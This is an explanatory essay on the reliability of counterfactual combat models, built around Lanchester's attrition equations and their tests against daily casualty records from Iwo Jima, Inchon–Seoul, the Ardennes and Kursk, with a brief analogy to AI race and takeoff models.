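# How far to trust quantitative counterfactual models of AI races and conflicts

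## What a quantitative counterfactual model is, with Lanchester's equations as the example

A quantitative counterfactual model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that an analyst runs twice, once with things as they were and once with something changed. The difference between the two results is the answer to a "what if" question. Historians and military planners use such models to ask questions such as whether a larger landing force would have taken an island sooner. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) races, in which companies or states compete to be first with more powerful AI, use them to ask what would follow if a leading company delayed training its next system, or if two rival states agreed to slow down. Nobody can rerun an AI race to check the answers. Combat models are a good way to find out how far to trust such answers, because since the 1950s researchers have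 compared these models with daily records of real battles.

Every model of this kind has a structure, which is a set of equations describing how quantities affect one another. It also has numbers, such as how many soldiers each side starts with and how fast they cause losses. The baseline run uses the numbers as they were. The changed run keeps the structure but alters one number or arrangement. The analyst then subtracts one result from the other.

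Casualty lists from the actual landing can show whether the baseline run comes out about right, but there are none for the larger landing, which never happened. The changed run therefore depends on the assumption that the model's structure and numbers would still be right in that case, and most of the problems with these models come from that assumption.

### Where Lanchester's equations came from

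Analysts still calculate losses in combat models with a pair of equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester published in October 1914, in a series of articles on military aircraft for the journal *Engineering*. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) describe the equations and their extensions as widely used for this purpose. Lanchester reprinted the series as a book, *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), and called the part containing the equations a digression.

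Lanchester wanted to explain why a commander should concentrate his forces. Military writers agreed that he should, but Lanchester thought they treated the word "concentration" as if it had some virtue of its own. He argued that the advantage depends on the weapons. When men fought with swords, one man usually faced one man, so a general who brought twice as many men could not get twice as many into the fighting line. With rifles, everyone in range can fire at once, so each man in the smaller force comes under more fire than each man in the larger one. Lanchester expected this to hold best at sea and in the air, where a gunner always aims at a particular ship or aircraft. But Horwood, MacKay and Price, using data from several air campaigns, found that air combat does not follow his law and that attack and defence behave differently in it.

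In Russia, M. Osipov reached the same equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1915), published over five issues of a military journal. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, the American analysts who translated the articles, believe that Osipov worked independently of Lanchester, and they could find out almost nothing about him. They also point to an American naval officer, J. V. Chase, whose 1902 staff paper on the subject stayed classified until 1972. According to the military historian Lawrence (2017), Osipov's work apparently had no influence on Soviet military analysis, though a Soviet journal reprinted it in 1988 to show that a Russian had developed the equations too.

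Lanchester knew that many readers would find the exercise ridiculous, because morale, leadership and luck also affect battles. He replied that everyone already compared armies by counting them, and that counting is also mathematics, only cruder. He did not claim that his equations accounted for morale.

### The square law and the linear law

Suppose Blue has B fighters and Red has R. Each Red fighter puts r Blue fighters out of action per day, and each Blue fighter puts b Red fighters out of action per day. These rates, r and b, are the attrition coefficients. If everyone can aim at someone, a side's losses per day depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

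dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Here dB/dt means the rate at which Blue's numbers change. Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time and leaves dB/dR = rR/bB, or bB dB = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives

bB² − rR² = constant.

This is the square law. The quantity on the left stays constant throughout the battle, so its sign at the start determines the winner. If it is positive, Blue's numbers cannot reach zero, so Blue wins. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

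Osipov also reached this result by plain arithmetic, which makes the mechanism easier to see. If 1,000 riflemen fight 800, and each rifleman hits 0.04 of a man per unit of time, the larger side loses 32 men (0.04 × 800) in the first unit and the smaller side loses 40. That leaves 968 against 760, so in the next unit the losses are 30 and 39. The gap keeps widening because the smaller side loses more men each time, so its fire weakens faster. When all 800 are gone, 600 of the 1,000 remain.

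Quality matters much less than numbers here. Lanchester imagined a machine gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen and asked how many such gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The answer is 250, so each gunner is worth four riflemen rather than sixteen. The enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire it would otherwise have spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long.

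The linear law applies when the two sides fire into an area without picking targets, as with shelling a ridge where the enemy is known to be. Twice as many guns make twice as many hits, but so do twice as many men on the ridge. Losses per day then depend on both sides' numbers multiplied together:

dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the numbers and leaves dB/dR = r/b, so the constant quantity is bB − rR. Fighting strength is now effectiveness times the number of men, so concentrating forces brings no special advantage. Lanchester thought this also came close to describing ancient warfare. *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2016) points out that the match is imperfect, because losses per day in a line of duels depend on how many pairs are fighting, while the equations above expose every man to every enemy.

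Both laws fit into one formula, which Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, used with the two powers left open:

losses per day = coefficient × (enemy numbers)^p × (own numbers)^q

Setting p and q to 1 or 0 gives Lanchester's laws. The formula also covers the later logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

| Law | p | q | A side's losses per day are proportional to | What stays constant |
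|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | enemy numbers | bB² − rR² |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | enemy numbers × own numbers | bB − rR |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | own numbers | b log B − r log R |

The logarithmic law looks odd because the enemy's numbers don't appear in it. It came from the results of tank trials, but it would also describe an army losing men mainly to disease.

The powers p and q can take any value in between. As long as p − q is not −1, the constant quantity is bB^α − rR^α, where α = 1 + p − q. α is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law, and numbers matter more than quality whenever α is above 1. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls it dangerous to give up clear assumptions and let the data choose the powers, and notes that the best-fitting values differ enormously from battle to battle.

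### The same battle under two laws

In this example, Blue has 1,000 fighters and Red has 700, and they fight until one side has nobody left. The fighters are of equal quality, so r and b are equal and cancel out.

In the baseline run, Blue wins under the square law with √(1,000² − 700²) survivors, or about 714. In the changed run, Blue's 1,000 arrive as two groups of 500, the second arriving after the first has fought to the end. Red beats the first group and has √(700² − 500²) men left, or about 490. The second group then beats those 490 with only 100 survivors, 614 fewer than in the baseline. MacKay's general rule is that splitting a force into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its fighting strength by N. Here, Blue's strength falls from 1,000² to 500,000, against Red's 490,000, so Blue only just wins.

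Under the linear law, Blue wins the single battle with 1,000 − 700 = 300 survivors. If Blue arrives in two groups of 500, Red has 700 − 500 = 200 left after defeating the first, and the second group wins with 500 − 200 = 300 survivors, the same number as in the single battle.

Both cases have the same armies, equal fighters and the same change of plan. Whether the split leads to the loss of 614 men or none depends entirely on the model's structure, which the analyst chose before putting in any numbers.

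Lanchester made such a calculation himself for the battle of Trafalgar. Nelson's memorandum of October 1805 assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish. If the fleets had fought in the traditional parallel lines, then by the square law the enemy would have finished with √(46² − 40²), or about 23 ships, and the British with none. Nelson planned to throw 32 ships at one half of the enemy line while the other 8 held up the rest. That gives the British a strength of 32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058, so they come out ahead by the equivalent of about five and a half ships. Lanchester concluded that with the old tactics it was extremely doubtful whether even superior seamanship and gunnery could have saved the British from defeat.

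The result is impressive, but little evidence supports it. The calculation treats all the ships as equal and assumes a fight to the last one. It also models Nelson's plan rather than the actual battle, in which 27 British ships attacked in two columns, instead of three, against 33 enemy ships. Above all, it assumes the square law. Lanchester was struck by how closely Nelson's division of his fleet matched the best ratio in theory, but that is evidence about Nelson's judgement, not about how fast ships of the line actually put each other out of action.

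### Fitting a model to the record

Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches a known record. If 500 Red soldiers caused 20 Blue casualties on Monday, the square law needs a coefficient of 20/500, or 0.04 casualties per Red soldier per day. The analyst can then use the same coefficient to estimate Tuesday's casualties.

The result depends on which law the analyst assumes. Osipov estimated how many riflemen one cannon was worth from the combined figures for Borodino, Lützen and Waterloo. He got 143 under the square law and 59 under a rule in which troop numbers matter less. His translators got about 29 when they redid the second calculation. Osipov reasonably concluded that such estimates are unreliable.

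R-squared is the usual score for how well a calibrated model fits. It is the share of the variation in the data that the model reproduces. Suppose a side lost 10, 20 and 30 men on three successive days. The average is 20, and the squared distances from the average add up to 200. If a model gives 12, 20 and 28, its squared errors add up to 8, and R-squared is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. A model that gives the average, 20, every day scores 0. One that gives 30, 20 and 10 has squared errors of 800 and scores −3, because it fits worse than the average does.

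The name is used for more than one calculation. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, scored models by the squared correlation, which measures only how close the points come to a straight line when the model's figures are plotted against the real ones. The backwards model, with its figures of 30, 20 and 10, would score a perfect 1 on this measure.

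Even a high, correctly computed score may mean little if the analyst tuned the model on the same data. An out-of-sample test checks the model against events the analyst didn't use to build or calibrate it. For example, one could fit the coefficients to the first ten days of a battle, then test the model on the next ten days without changing them.

Osipov tested the laws on 38 battles of the 19th and early 20th centuries, from Austerlitz to Mukden, using the weaker side's known casualties to calculate the stronger side's. The stronger sides actually lost 603,000 men in all. The square law gave 495,000, while a rule halfway between the linear and square laws, with α equal to 1.5, gave 599,000. This was remarkable work for 1915, but Osipov compared the formulas on the same battles he used to choose between them. In the 15 battles with the smallest armies, the square law was closer. It gave 120,000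 and the compromise gave 147,000, against a real figure of 121,000. He therefore recommended different rules for different sizes of army. He may have been right, but checking would have required another set of battles.

### Why a model can match the past and be wrong about a change

Suppose the earlier battle between Blue's 1,000 fighters and Red's 700 really took place, with Blue arriving all together, and 714 Blue fighters and no Red ones survived. The square law fits this result if the fighters on both sides are equally effective. The linear law fits equally well if each Blue fighter is about two and a half times as effective as each Red one, since Blue lost 286 fighters while Red lost 700. The starting and final numbers therefore don't favour either model.

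Both models fit history perfectly, but they differ by 614 men on the question the analyst cares about, which is how many of Blue's men would have survived if Blue had arrived in two groups. Under the square law, 100 survive. Under the recalibrated linear law, the first 500 destroy the whole Red force and lose 286 men, so the second group never fights and 714 survive.

This is underdetermination, where several models fit the same record but give different predictions about what a change would do. It is normal in older battle data. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) observe in *Putting the art before the force* that when the record gives only the strengths at the beginning and the end, one battle supports the square and linear laws equally. Daily figures help, but they need to cover both sides. Stymfal had daily figures for the Americans at Iwo Jima but not for the Japanese, and found a wide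 range of values for p and q that all scored above 0.99.

A model whose structure was right for the past can also become wrong when the process it describes changes. Such a change is called a structural break, and numbers estimated before it no longer hold. If a garrison fights in the open for a week and then moves into bunkers, coefficients estimated from the first week will overstate its losses in the second.

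Lanchester also gave a stronger example, in which the law itself changes. A hundred machine gunners face 1,200 riflemen, and each gun is again worth sixteen rifles. At long range both sides are firing into an area, so the linear law applies and the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner they hit. At that rate, 25 gunners are left when the last rifleman falls. But if the riflemen rush close enough to aim at individual gunners, the square law applies. Even if half of them fall on the way, their strength is 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000, so the riflemen win. A model calibrated on the long-range firing would fit that data very well but wrongly predict that the gunners would win.

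Another problem is that people choose the numbers that end up in the record. A fire service sends more engines to bigger fires, so its records show more damage where more engines went, and a model fitted to them would imply that sending fewer engines would reduce damage. The military analyst L. R. Speight suggested that battle data might have the same flaw. Commanders decide how many troops to commit according to the losses they expect, and this could make a side's losses appear to depend on its own numbers, as in the logarithmic law. Pincombe and colleagues tested this idea on data from Kursk, the German–Soviet battle of 1943. They accepted that commanders balance their forces this way but doubted that it explained the pattern, because it would do so only if the underlying fighting followed the square and linear laws, and they found no sign of either.

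They did find that, from the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day had no connection with how many German soldiers were in action. This should worry anyone planning to ask what would have happened if the Germans had sent more men. The Lanchester laws use the number of soldiers to stand for the number of people shooting. If that link fails, changing the number of soldiers in the model does not correspond to any particular change in the battle.

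Finally, the opponent may react. In the example with 1,000 and 700, Red fights the same way whether it sees 1,000 men coming or 500. A real commander might dig in against the larger force and charge the smaller one, which would change the attrition coefficients. The equations hold these coefficients fixed, although in any detailed sense they are constant only for short periods and over small areas. A model that is adequate for reconstructing a battle may therefore be useless for replanning it, so validation, which means establishing how well a model represents the real world, always has to be for a stated use.

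Two families of models apply the same reasoning to AI. A race model comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its players are rivals who decide how fast or how safely to develop a technology, with a prize for whoever develops it first. The numbers include the size of the prize and the chance that haste causes a disaster, and a changed run might add another competitor. A takeoff model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. A changed run might pause training for six months to see how far that moves the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Both are harder to calibrate than anything Osipov attempted, because he had 38 finished battles and the race to build more powerful AI is still going on. A takeoff model also faces a structural break, because it is calibrated on years when people did nearly all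 the research but has to predict a period when they no longer do.

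## Daily casualty records from Iwo Jima, Inchon–Seoul, the Ardennes and Kursk

Researchers need daily figures to test the Lanchester laws on a single battle, and few battles have them. Most of the tests use Iwo Jima in 1945, the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950, the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943. The square law owes much of its reputation to Iwo Jima, which it fit almost perfectly, but the laws fit the other three badly.

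### Iwo Jima

American forces landed on Iwo Jima, a heavily fortified Japanese island, on 19 February 1945. The record starts with 54,000 American troops. Another 6,000 arrived on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth, for a total of 73,000. American records give the killed, wounded and missing for each of 36 days, 20,865 in total. The only usable figures for the Japanese are their troop strength at the start, 21,500, and at the end, roughly zero.

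J. H. Engel filled this gap in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) by using the square law itself. He divided the 21,500 Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths to get 0.0106 Japanese put out of action per American per day, then used that rate to calculate how many Japanese should have been left each day. Dividing the American losses by the sum of these calculated strengths gave 0.0544 American casualties per Japanese soldier per day. For this second step he used only the first 29 days, because commanders declared the island secure at that point and he felt that the later fighting was different. The resulting curve of American strength lay close to the real one, but Engel judged the fit by eye, without a numerical score, and his daily Japanese strengths came from the law he was testing.

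Stymfal calculated the score in 2022, an R-squared of 0.994. He also searched for the best coefficients for each law by simulating the battle day by day with a huge number of combinations. The square law again scored 0.994, the linear law 0.903 and the logarithmic law 0.941. When he let the powers p and q vary, the best pair was p = 1.05 and q = 0, which is almost exactly the square law. But 0 was the lowest value of q he tried, so the true best value may well be negative.

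All of these scores are for the number of Americans still in action each day, which is easy to fit. Every model starts from the correct 54,000 and receives the reinforcements on the correct days. An error of 500 in one day's casualties then changes the force by less than 1%, and an opposite error a few days later cancels it.

A model with exactly 580 American casualties every day, the average for the battle, leaves out the Japanese force entirely. It scores 0 on daily losses by definition. On Stymfal's measure, the squared correlation, it scores about 0.91, slightly higher than the linear law, even though it overestimates American strength by up to 5,900 men.

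Stymfal's appendix lists the daily strengths, so we can score the same fits on daily losses. Engel's version of the square law drops from 0.99 to 0.68, the logarithmic law from 0.94 to 0.07 and the linear law from 0.90 to about zero. This test is a little unfair to the last two, since Stymfal chose their coefficients to match strength, but it clearly reveals a real difference between the laws that was hard to see in the near-perfect strength scores. American casualties fell from about 1,100 a day in the first week to about 70 a day in the last, and only Engel's fit declines at about the right pace.

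### Doubling the landing force

We can compare a landing of all 73,000 Americans on the first day with a landing of 146,000, using Stymfal's best coefficients for each law. Like him, we calculate the battle one day at a time. We stop when no Japanese are left or after 36 days.

| Law | R-squared, remaining strength | American losses with 73,000 | American losses with 146,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.994 | 18,800 | 8,800 |
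| Linear | 0.903 | 21,600 | 21,700 |
| Logarithmic | 0.941 | 23,500 | 47,100 |

All three baseline figures are within about 13% of the real loss of 20,865. After the change, the largest answer is more than five times the smallest. (If the square law runs continuously instead of in daily steps, its two figures are 18,300 and 8,200.)

Under the square law, doubling the American force doubles the rate at which it puts the Japanese out of action. The battle lasts 15 days instead of 34, so the Japanese have less time to cause casualties. Under the linear law, the fitted coefficients for the two sides are almost equal, so the Americans lose about one man for every Japanese casualty, whatever the size of their force. Doubling the force only shortens the battle. Under the logarithmic law, the Americans lose 1.1% of their force every day, so doubling the force doubles their casualties.

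The logarithmic fit gives absurd results for the Japanese side. More than half of the remaining Japanese become casualties each day, and fewer than 150 are left after a week. Yet the Americans keep losing 1.1% a day for another month, and more than three quarters of the 47,100 casualties come after that first week. Checking the fit against the American record could not reveal this problem, because American losses under this law don't depend on Japanese numbers. Any Japanese loss rate above about 12% a day would have given the same 0.941.

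Of the three fits, the square law, with its figure of 8,800, fits the record best, but a fourth model matches daily American losses about as well, scoring 0.67 against 0.68 for Engel's fit. It assumes that the width of the front set the pace of the battle, so that the Japanese lost about 600 men a day however many Americans were ashore, and that each remaining Japanese soldier caused 0.052 American casualties a day. With 146,000 men ashore, this model still gives about 20,900 American casualties, so doubling the force from 73,000 does not reduce them.

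Stymfal's account gives some reason to take this model seriously. He writes that the Americans cleared cave positions at a consistent rate throughout the battle, and that the troops who were busy at the southern end of the island for the first four days would have been little use in the north because there was not enough room at the front. The square law assumes that all 146,000 troops could have landed at once and found targets, and that the Japanese would have fought the same way against twice as many men. The saving of 10,000 casualties comes from these assumptions. Daily Japanese figures would help to test them, but the number of Americans in the battle only varied between about 51,000 and 66,000.

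### Inchon–Seoul

In September 1950, American troops landed at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, and fought their way to Seoul. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on this campaign, counting only men and modelling only the American casualties. Besides ordinary regression, they used the Akaike information criterion and a variant of it. Both penalise a model for each extra parameter, so a more complicated model scores better only if its closer fit outweighs the penalty.

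A single square law with constant coefficients did not fit the data, which looked more like three separate battles of six or seven days, each with its own coefficients. In Stymfal's reading, even this version did not fit well enough. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that nobody had proved or disproved the square law as a general rule of warfare, and they asked for more daily data covering both sides.

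### The Ardennes

The Ardennes campaign began in December 1944 with Germany's last big offensive in the west. A database completed in 1989 covers both sides for 33 days, and three groups of researchers have each used it to support a different law.

Bracken used ten of the days, five with the Germans attacking and five with the Allies attacking. He combined men and equipment into one number for each side, counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. He tried a grid of values for the coefficients and powers and picked the set with the smallest squared errors. He did this for four models, with and without support troops and with and without a factor for which side was attacking. He concluded that the linear law fitted all four.

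That is a generous description of his results. The best powers were p = 1 and q = 1 only for combat troops with the attack factor included. Without that factor, they were 1.3 and 0.7. When support troops were included, they were 0.8 and 1.2 with the attack factor, and 1.2 and 0.8 without it. The quantity α = 1 + p − q, which determines how much numbers matter compared with quality, ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 across these cases. A commander gains a lot by concentrating his forces if α is 1.6, but would do better to split them up if it is 0.6.

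Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign instead of ten days, added the missions flown by aircraft, and counted all reinforcements as present from the beginning. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. His best model, as Stymfal reports it, had p = 0 and q = 3, so a side's losses depended on the cube of its own numbers and not on the enemy's. If this model were used to answer a "what if" question, doubling the size of an army would multiply its casualties by eight. In a passage that Pincombe and colleagues quote, Fricker interprets the result more modestly, describing the chance of a kill as essentially constant over the range of enemy strengths in the data. This leaves open what happens outside that range.

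Hung, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2005) then got a better fit from the square law by adding an attack factor and a date on which the battle changes phase.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of days, what counts as strength, and the fitting method. Fricker took logarithms of the data, which turns the formula into a straight line that ordinary regression can fit. But the best line through the logarithms is not always the best fit to the casualties. Dinges (2001) illustrates this in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* with the numbers 1, 10 and 100. Their average is 37, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10. A method based on logarithms therefore gives less weight to the bloodiest days.

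These choices matter because, as Lucas and Turkes found, a wide variety of Lanchester models fit the Ardennes data about equally well, so a small change in method is enough to change which law fits best. R-squared was around 0.3 for the three basic laws and fell below 0.1 when they counted only soldiers.

### Kursk

At Kursk in July 1943, the Germans attacked a large bulge in the Soviet front. The database covers the southern side of the battle from 4 to 18 July and draws on German and Soviet archives. There was little fighting on the first day, which leaves 14 usable days.

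In *Fitting Lanchester and Other Equations to the Battle of Kursk Data* (2000), Turker Turkes tried 39 models on these data and found that none of the original Lanchester laws fitted. The parameters that Bracken and Fricker had estimated for the Ardennes did not fit either. This was an out-of-sample test, though a hard one, since the Soviet army differed from the American army.

Dinges suspected that Turkes had counted the wrong soldiers. On any day, many units were far from the enemy, and others were within reach but not fighting. The database distinguishes these groups, so he fitted the laws to three sets of units. He also used a computer to choose how much a tank, a personnel carrier or an artillery piece should count compared with a soldier. His R-squared values are for daily losses and Stymfal's are for remaining strength, so they are not comparable.

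| Units counted at Kursk | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Units in contact with the enemy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Units actually fighting | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The improvement in the last row is large, and Dinges considered the linear law an excellent fit for fighting units. But the number of men in fighting units partly measures how much fighting there was, so it would rise and fall with casualties under almost any theory of combat. On 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, about 253,000 Soviet soldiers were in fighting units, and those units lost 18,000 men. Five days later only 38,000 were in fighting units, and they lost 457. Nobody knows this number in advance either, so a planner who wants to know what another 50,000 men would have done first needs some other way to work out how many of them would have fought.

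The data hardly constrain how many soldiers a tank is worth, which is another reason for caution. In the best linear fit, a tank counted the same as one soldier, the lowest weight Dinges allowed, although many people call Kursk the greatest tank battle in history. When he fitted the square law to all combat units, a tank counted as 479 soldiers. Replacing his best weights with Bracken's in the linear fit lowered R-squared only from 0.62 to 0.55.

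### The flat error surface

A fitting method looks for the pair of powers, p and q, that gives the lowest total squared error when the model uses the best coefficients for that pair. If the error rises steeply on all sides of the minimum, every sensible method finds the same pair. Turkes mapped the error for Kursk and found that it changes little across a wide range of pairs, with the answers from different researchers' methods scattered across that range.

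For all combat units, Turkes's regression gave p = 5.75 and q = 3.34, with an R-squared of 0.11. Bracken's grid search, applied to the same data, gave p = 0.1 and q = 2.0, with an R-squared of 0.09. Doubling the enemy's numbers would multiply a side's losses by 54 with the regression's powers, but increase them by 7% with the grid search's. A more thorough search by Dinges raised R-squared to 0.24, with p at 5.7, but left three quarters of the variation unexplained.

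The casualty tables show why the plain is so wide. During the 14 days, the total number of German combat troops stayed between 294,000 and 307,000, while daily German losses ranged from 949 to 6,192. Either losses depend on troop numbers raised to an enormous power, or something other than the 4% variation in troop numbers caused losses to vary more than sixfold. The record has no days on which the army was much larger or smaller, so we can't learn from it what doubling an army does.

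The record is also short. Fourteen days and two sides give 28 casualty figures from which to estimate the model's two coefficients and two powers. That might be enough if the figures were independent, but each day's fighting affects the next. A single day can also dominate the fit. On 12 July the Soviets lost 19,422 men, over 60% more than on any other day. Dinges thought it impractical to give tanks, carriers and artillery separate equations, since each type would need another four parameters. He chose the weights by computer, which adds three more numbers to the original four.

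Lucas and Turkes concluded from the flat surface that "it does not matter which of these laws you use", because with the right coefficients they all give about the same result. That is true for reproducing the battles that took place, but the choice of law matters greatly when estimating what a larger force would have done, as the Iwo Jima calculation shows.

### Have the equations failed?

Christopher Lawrence, whose Dupuy Institute built the Ardennes and Kursk databases, thinks the matter is settled. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed*, he lists nine tests published or written since the 1970s. He argues that none of them established the square law and none really established the linear law. He adds that no test against real combat data has shown that the equations apply to fighting on land, and that Lanchester did not think they should. Yet the armed forces had been building them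 into models of ground combat since the late 1960s, without rigorous testing.

Lawrence calls the nine tests separate and independent. The researchers mostly worked independently, but seven of the nine tests analyse the Ardennes, Kursk or both, so the evidence comes from fewer battles than the count suggests. His list starts after 1975, so it omits Engel's study of Iwo Jima. That study is the obvious counterexample, but a weak one because there are no daily figures for Japanese casualties.

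Defenders of the equations can point to the better fits for units that were actually fighting. Splitting Kursk into phases also improved the fit, but once the phase was known, the number of soldiers on each side added almost nothing. In a 2004 paper, Lucas and Dinges divided the battle into four phases: the German attack on prepared defences, the attack on hasty defences, the defence against the Soviet counterattack and the withdrawal. With separate coefficients for each phase, R-squared rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. Pincombe and colleagues note that simply using the average losses in each phase also gave 0.8.

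A better defence is that these battles are a poor test of Lanchester's theory. Lanchester was thinking of forces that can all fire at each other at once, but a campaign across a front of a hundred kilometres is a collection of smaller fights. Bracken expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law where the side with more men overall usually has no advantage at the point of contact. Stymfal similarly expects few other battles to resemble Iwo Jima, a fight to the death on a small island with no retreat and no change of attacker.

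This lets the equations stand as a description of some fights, but it does not help an analyst apply them to a campaign. Lawrence makes the same point about Lanchester's intentions as part of his case against the equations. Even air combat does not follow the square law. Lawrence is right that the daily records do not support using the laws to calculate losses in a land campaign. Campaign totals cannot show whether the laws hold in a single firefight.

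### Newer variants

A poor fit is easy to improve by adding parameters such as phases, attack factors and shift dates, some of which correspond to real changes in a battle. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019), which models tanks and artillery separately, reaches an R-squared of 1 when each day gets its own parameters. With a new coefficient for each side every day, any equation can match any record, but the match does not help predict the next day. Bracken, Dinges and Stymfal all scored their models on the same days they had used to fit them.

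Liang, Hu and colleagues (December 2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, do test their model on days it was not fitted to. They start from the square law and differentiate it once more, which gives an equation in which the change in a side's rate of loss depends only on that side's own numbers. To choose among the possible solutions, they borrow the physics principle that a system follows the path on which a quantity called the action is smallest. A force's predicted strength tomorrow is then its strength today multiplied by a fraction, which they re-estimate every day. The simplest version uses only the last two days and forecasts that the force will shrink by the same percentage tomorrow as it did today.

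They forecast one day ahead, using three ways of choosing which past days to include, and compared the results with a square law re-estimated in the same way. At Kursk, their model's R-squared was between 0.24 and 0.37 for Soviet forces and about 0.98 for German forces. The square law's R-squared there was always negative, at worst −10. For the Americans at Iwo Jima, R-squared was between 0.93 and 0.96 for their model and between 0.57 and 0.93 for the square law.

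The Iwo Jima scores are too good to be scores for daily casualties. In the most accurate version, the forecasts of American strength were wrong by 0.56% on average, or about 310 men a day in a force of some 56,000, while losses averaged 580 a day. With errors of that size, R-squared for daily casualties could not be much above 0.6. Liang and colleagues probably score the daily change in strength, which includes the 19,000 reinforcements that the model is given as known facts.

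Even so, forecasting tomorrow's casualties from today's is a fairer test than fitting the whole battle afterwards, and the model beats the square law at it. The paper does not compare the model with a simple forecast that tomorrow's casualties will equal today's, which might do nearly as well. The model's forecasts could help a commander decide how many replacements to order, but they are no use for planning a different battle, because the equation for a side's losses does not include the enemy's numbers. If twice as many Americans had landed on Iwo Jima, the model would predict twice as many American casualties, as the logarithmic law does.

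## Campaign simulations run against history and the rules for validating them

Military planners usually build attrition equations into a campaign simulation, a computer program that also simulates unit movement, supply and commanders' decisions. The simulation can be wrong in more ways than an equation alone, but it can also represent things the equation leaves out, such as which side is attacking and the terrain.

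The US Army's Stochastic Concepts Evaluation Model (STOCEM) is a useful example because its owners compared it in detail with a real campaign. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, so every run comes out differently. The program has no human players and works in half-day steps. In each step, a routine called ATCAL calculates the losses in every fight between brigades on one side and divisions on the other. ATCAL takes its kill rates from COSAGE, a separate simulation of small engagements that produces tables of kills per round fired for each weapon against each kind of target. Losses, terrain and posture then determine how far the attacker advances. At intervals of 12, 24, 48 and 96 hours, rules representing commanders at progressively higher levels choose missions and commit reserves, which determines who fights whom in the next step.

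A simulation could get the campaign wrong even if every one of these parts were right. Suppose the square law is exactly true, all fighters are equal, and Blue has 100 fighters in each of two valleys. The simulation's movement rule also puts 100 Red fighters in each valley, so it predicts that the two sides wipe each other out. But the real Red commander sends 150 north and 50 south. Red wins in the north with √(150² − 100²), or about 112 survivors, and Blue wins in the south with about 87. When the survivors meet, Red wins with about 71 left, a victory the simulation missed even though its attrition rule was exactly right.

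Small errors can also build up. A 32-day campaign has 64 half-day steps, and if each step makes the figure 1% too high and the errors compound, the final figure will be 89% too high. Errors can also cancel, so a total can be accurate even when its parts are wrong.

### The Army's test on the Ardennes

Walter Bauman of the US Army Concepts Analysis Agency used the combat model STOCEM to simulate the Ardennes campaign in a study called ARCAS. He finished the study in 1995 and summarised it the next year in the journal of the Military Operations Research Society. He describes ARCAS as the first attempt to test a fully automated combat model by simulating a large historical campaign.

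Bauman took the starting positions, strengths and equipment of both sides from the Ardennes database. Where no wartime figures existed for a weapon's effect, he estimated them from tests of similar weapons. He then simulated the period from 16 December 1944 to 17 January 1945 16 times and compared the results with the historical record at four-day intervals. He did not adjust the inputs to make the results match, which makes this a much better test than fitting equations to the same campaign.

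Historical data guided parts of the simulation, though. Each unit became available on the day it actually first fought, and reinforcements went to the same part of the front as they had historically. The inputs also delayed the Allied counteroffensive until enough reinforcements were in action.

| Output | Simulation compared with history |
|---|---|
| Furthest German advance | Similar distance and shape |
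| German retreat | Much too fast |
| Allied casualties | 12% too high |
| German casualties | 44% too high |
| Allied tanks lost | Close for 16 days, then too high |
| German tanks lost | Close for the first half, almost double by the end |
| Allied armoured personnel carriers lost | Much too high |
| Allied artillery lost | Almost none, against 195 guns in reality |
| German artillery lost | About half the real number |
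| German anti-tank weapons and mortars lost | Mostly three to six times too high |
| Ammunition fired | Allied tonnage similar, German much too high |

The most impressive result is the map of the front on the eighth day after the attack began, close to the high point of the German offensive. The simulated front had the same bulge as the real one, with a spike pointing towards the Belgian city of Namur. In the far south, the simulated Germans hardly moved, while the real ones advanced 13 km on average. Across the whole front, the average simulated position stayed close to the real one until the sixteenth day. Then the Allies counterattacked, and the simulated Germans fell back much faster than the real ones had.

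Bauman suspected that the program directed forces better than a human general would. It exploits every success with the same efficiency, while real commanders are cautious and unsure of what is in front of them. He also thought the movement rates might be theoretical ones that leave out delays from weather and supply.

The error in total Allied casualties is only 12% largely because errors in the different types of casualty cancel out. The model's shares of killed and wounded were each almost twice the real ones, while its share of captured and missing was about a third of the real figure and its share of disease and accidents about half. (These comparisons leave out 19–21 December, when the Germans encircled part of an American division.) An officer who used the model to plan hospital beds would have prepared for roughly twice as many wounded as there were.

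The artillery losses show a gap in the model's structure. The Germans overran most of the 195 Allied guns in the opening breakthrough, and STOCEM could not represent breakthroughs. Bauman argues that if we discount the breakthrough, both history and the simulation show negligible artillery losses, and he counts this as support for the model. This is too generous, because 86% of the losses came in the first twelve days, and discounting them removes nearly everything the model failed to predict.

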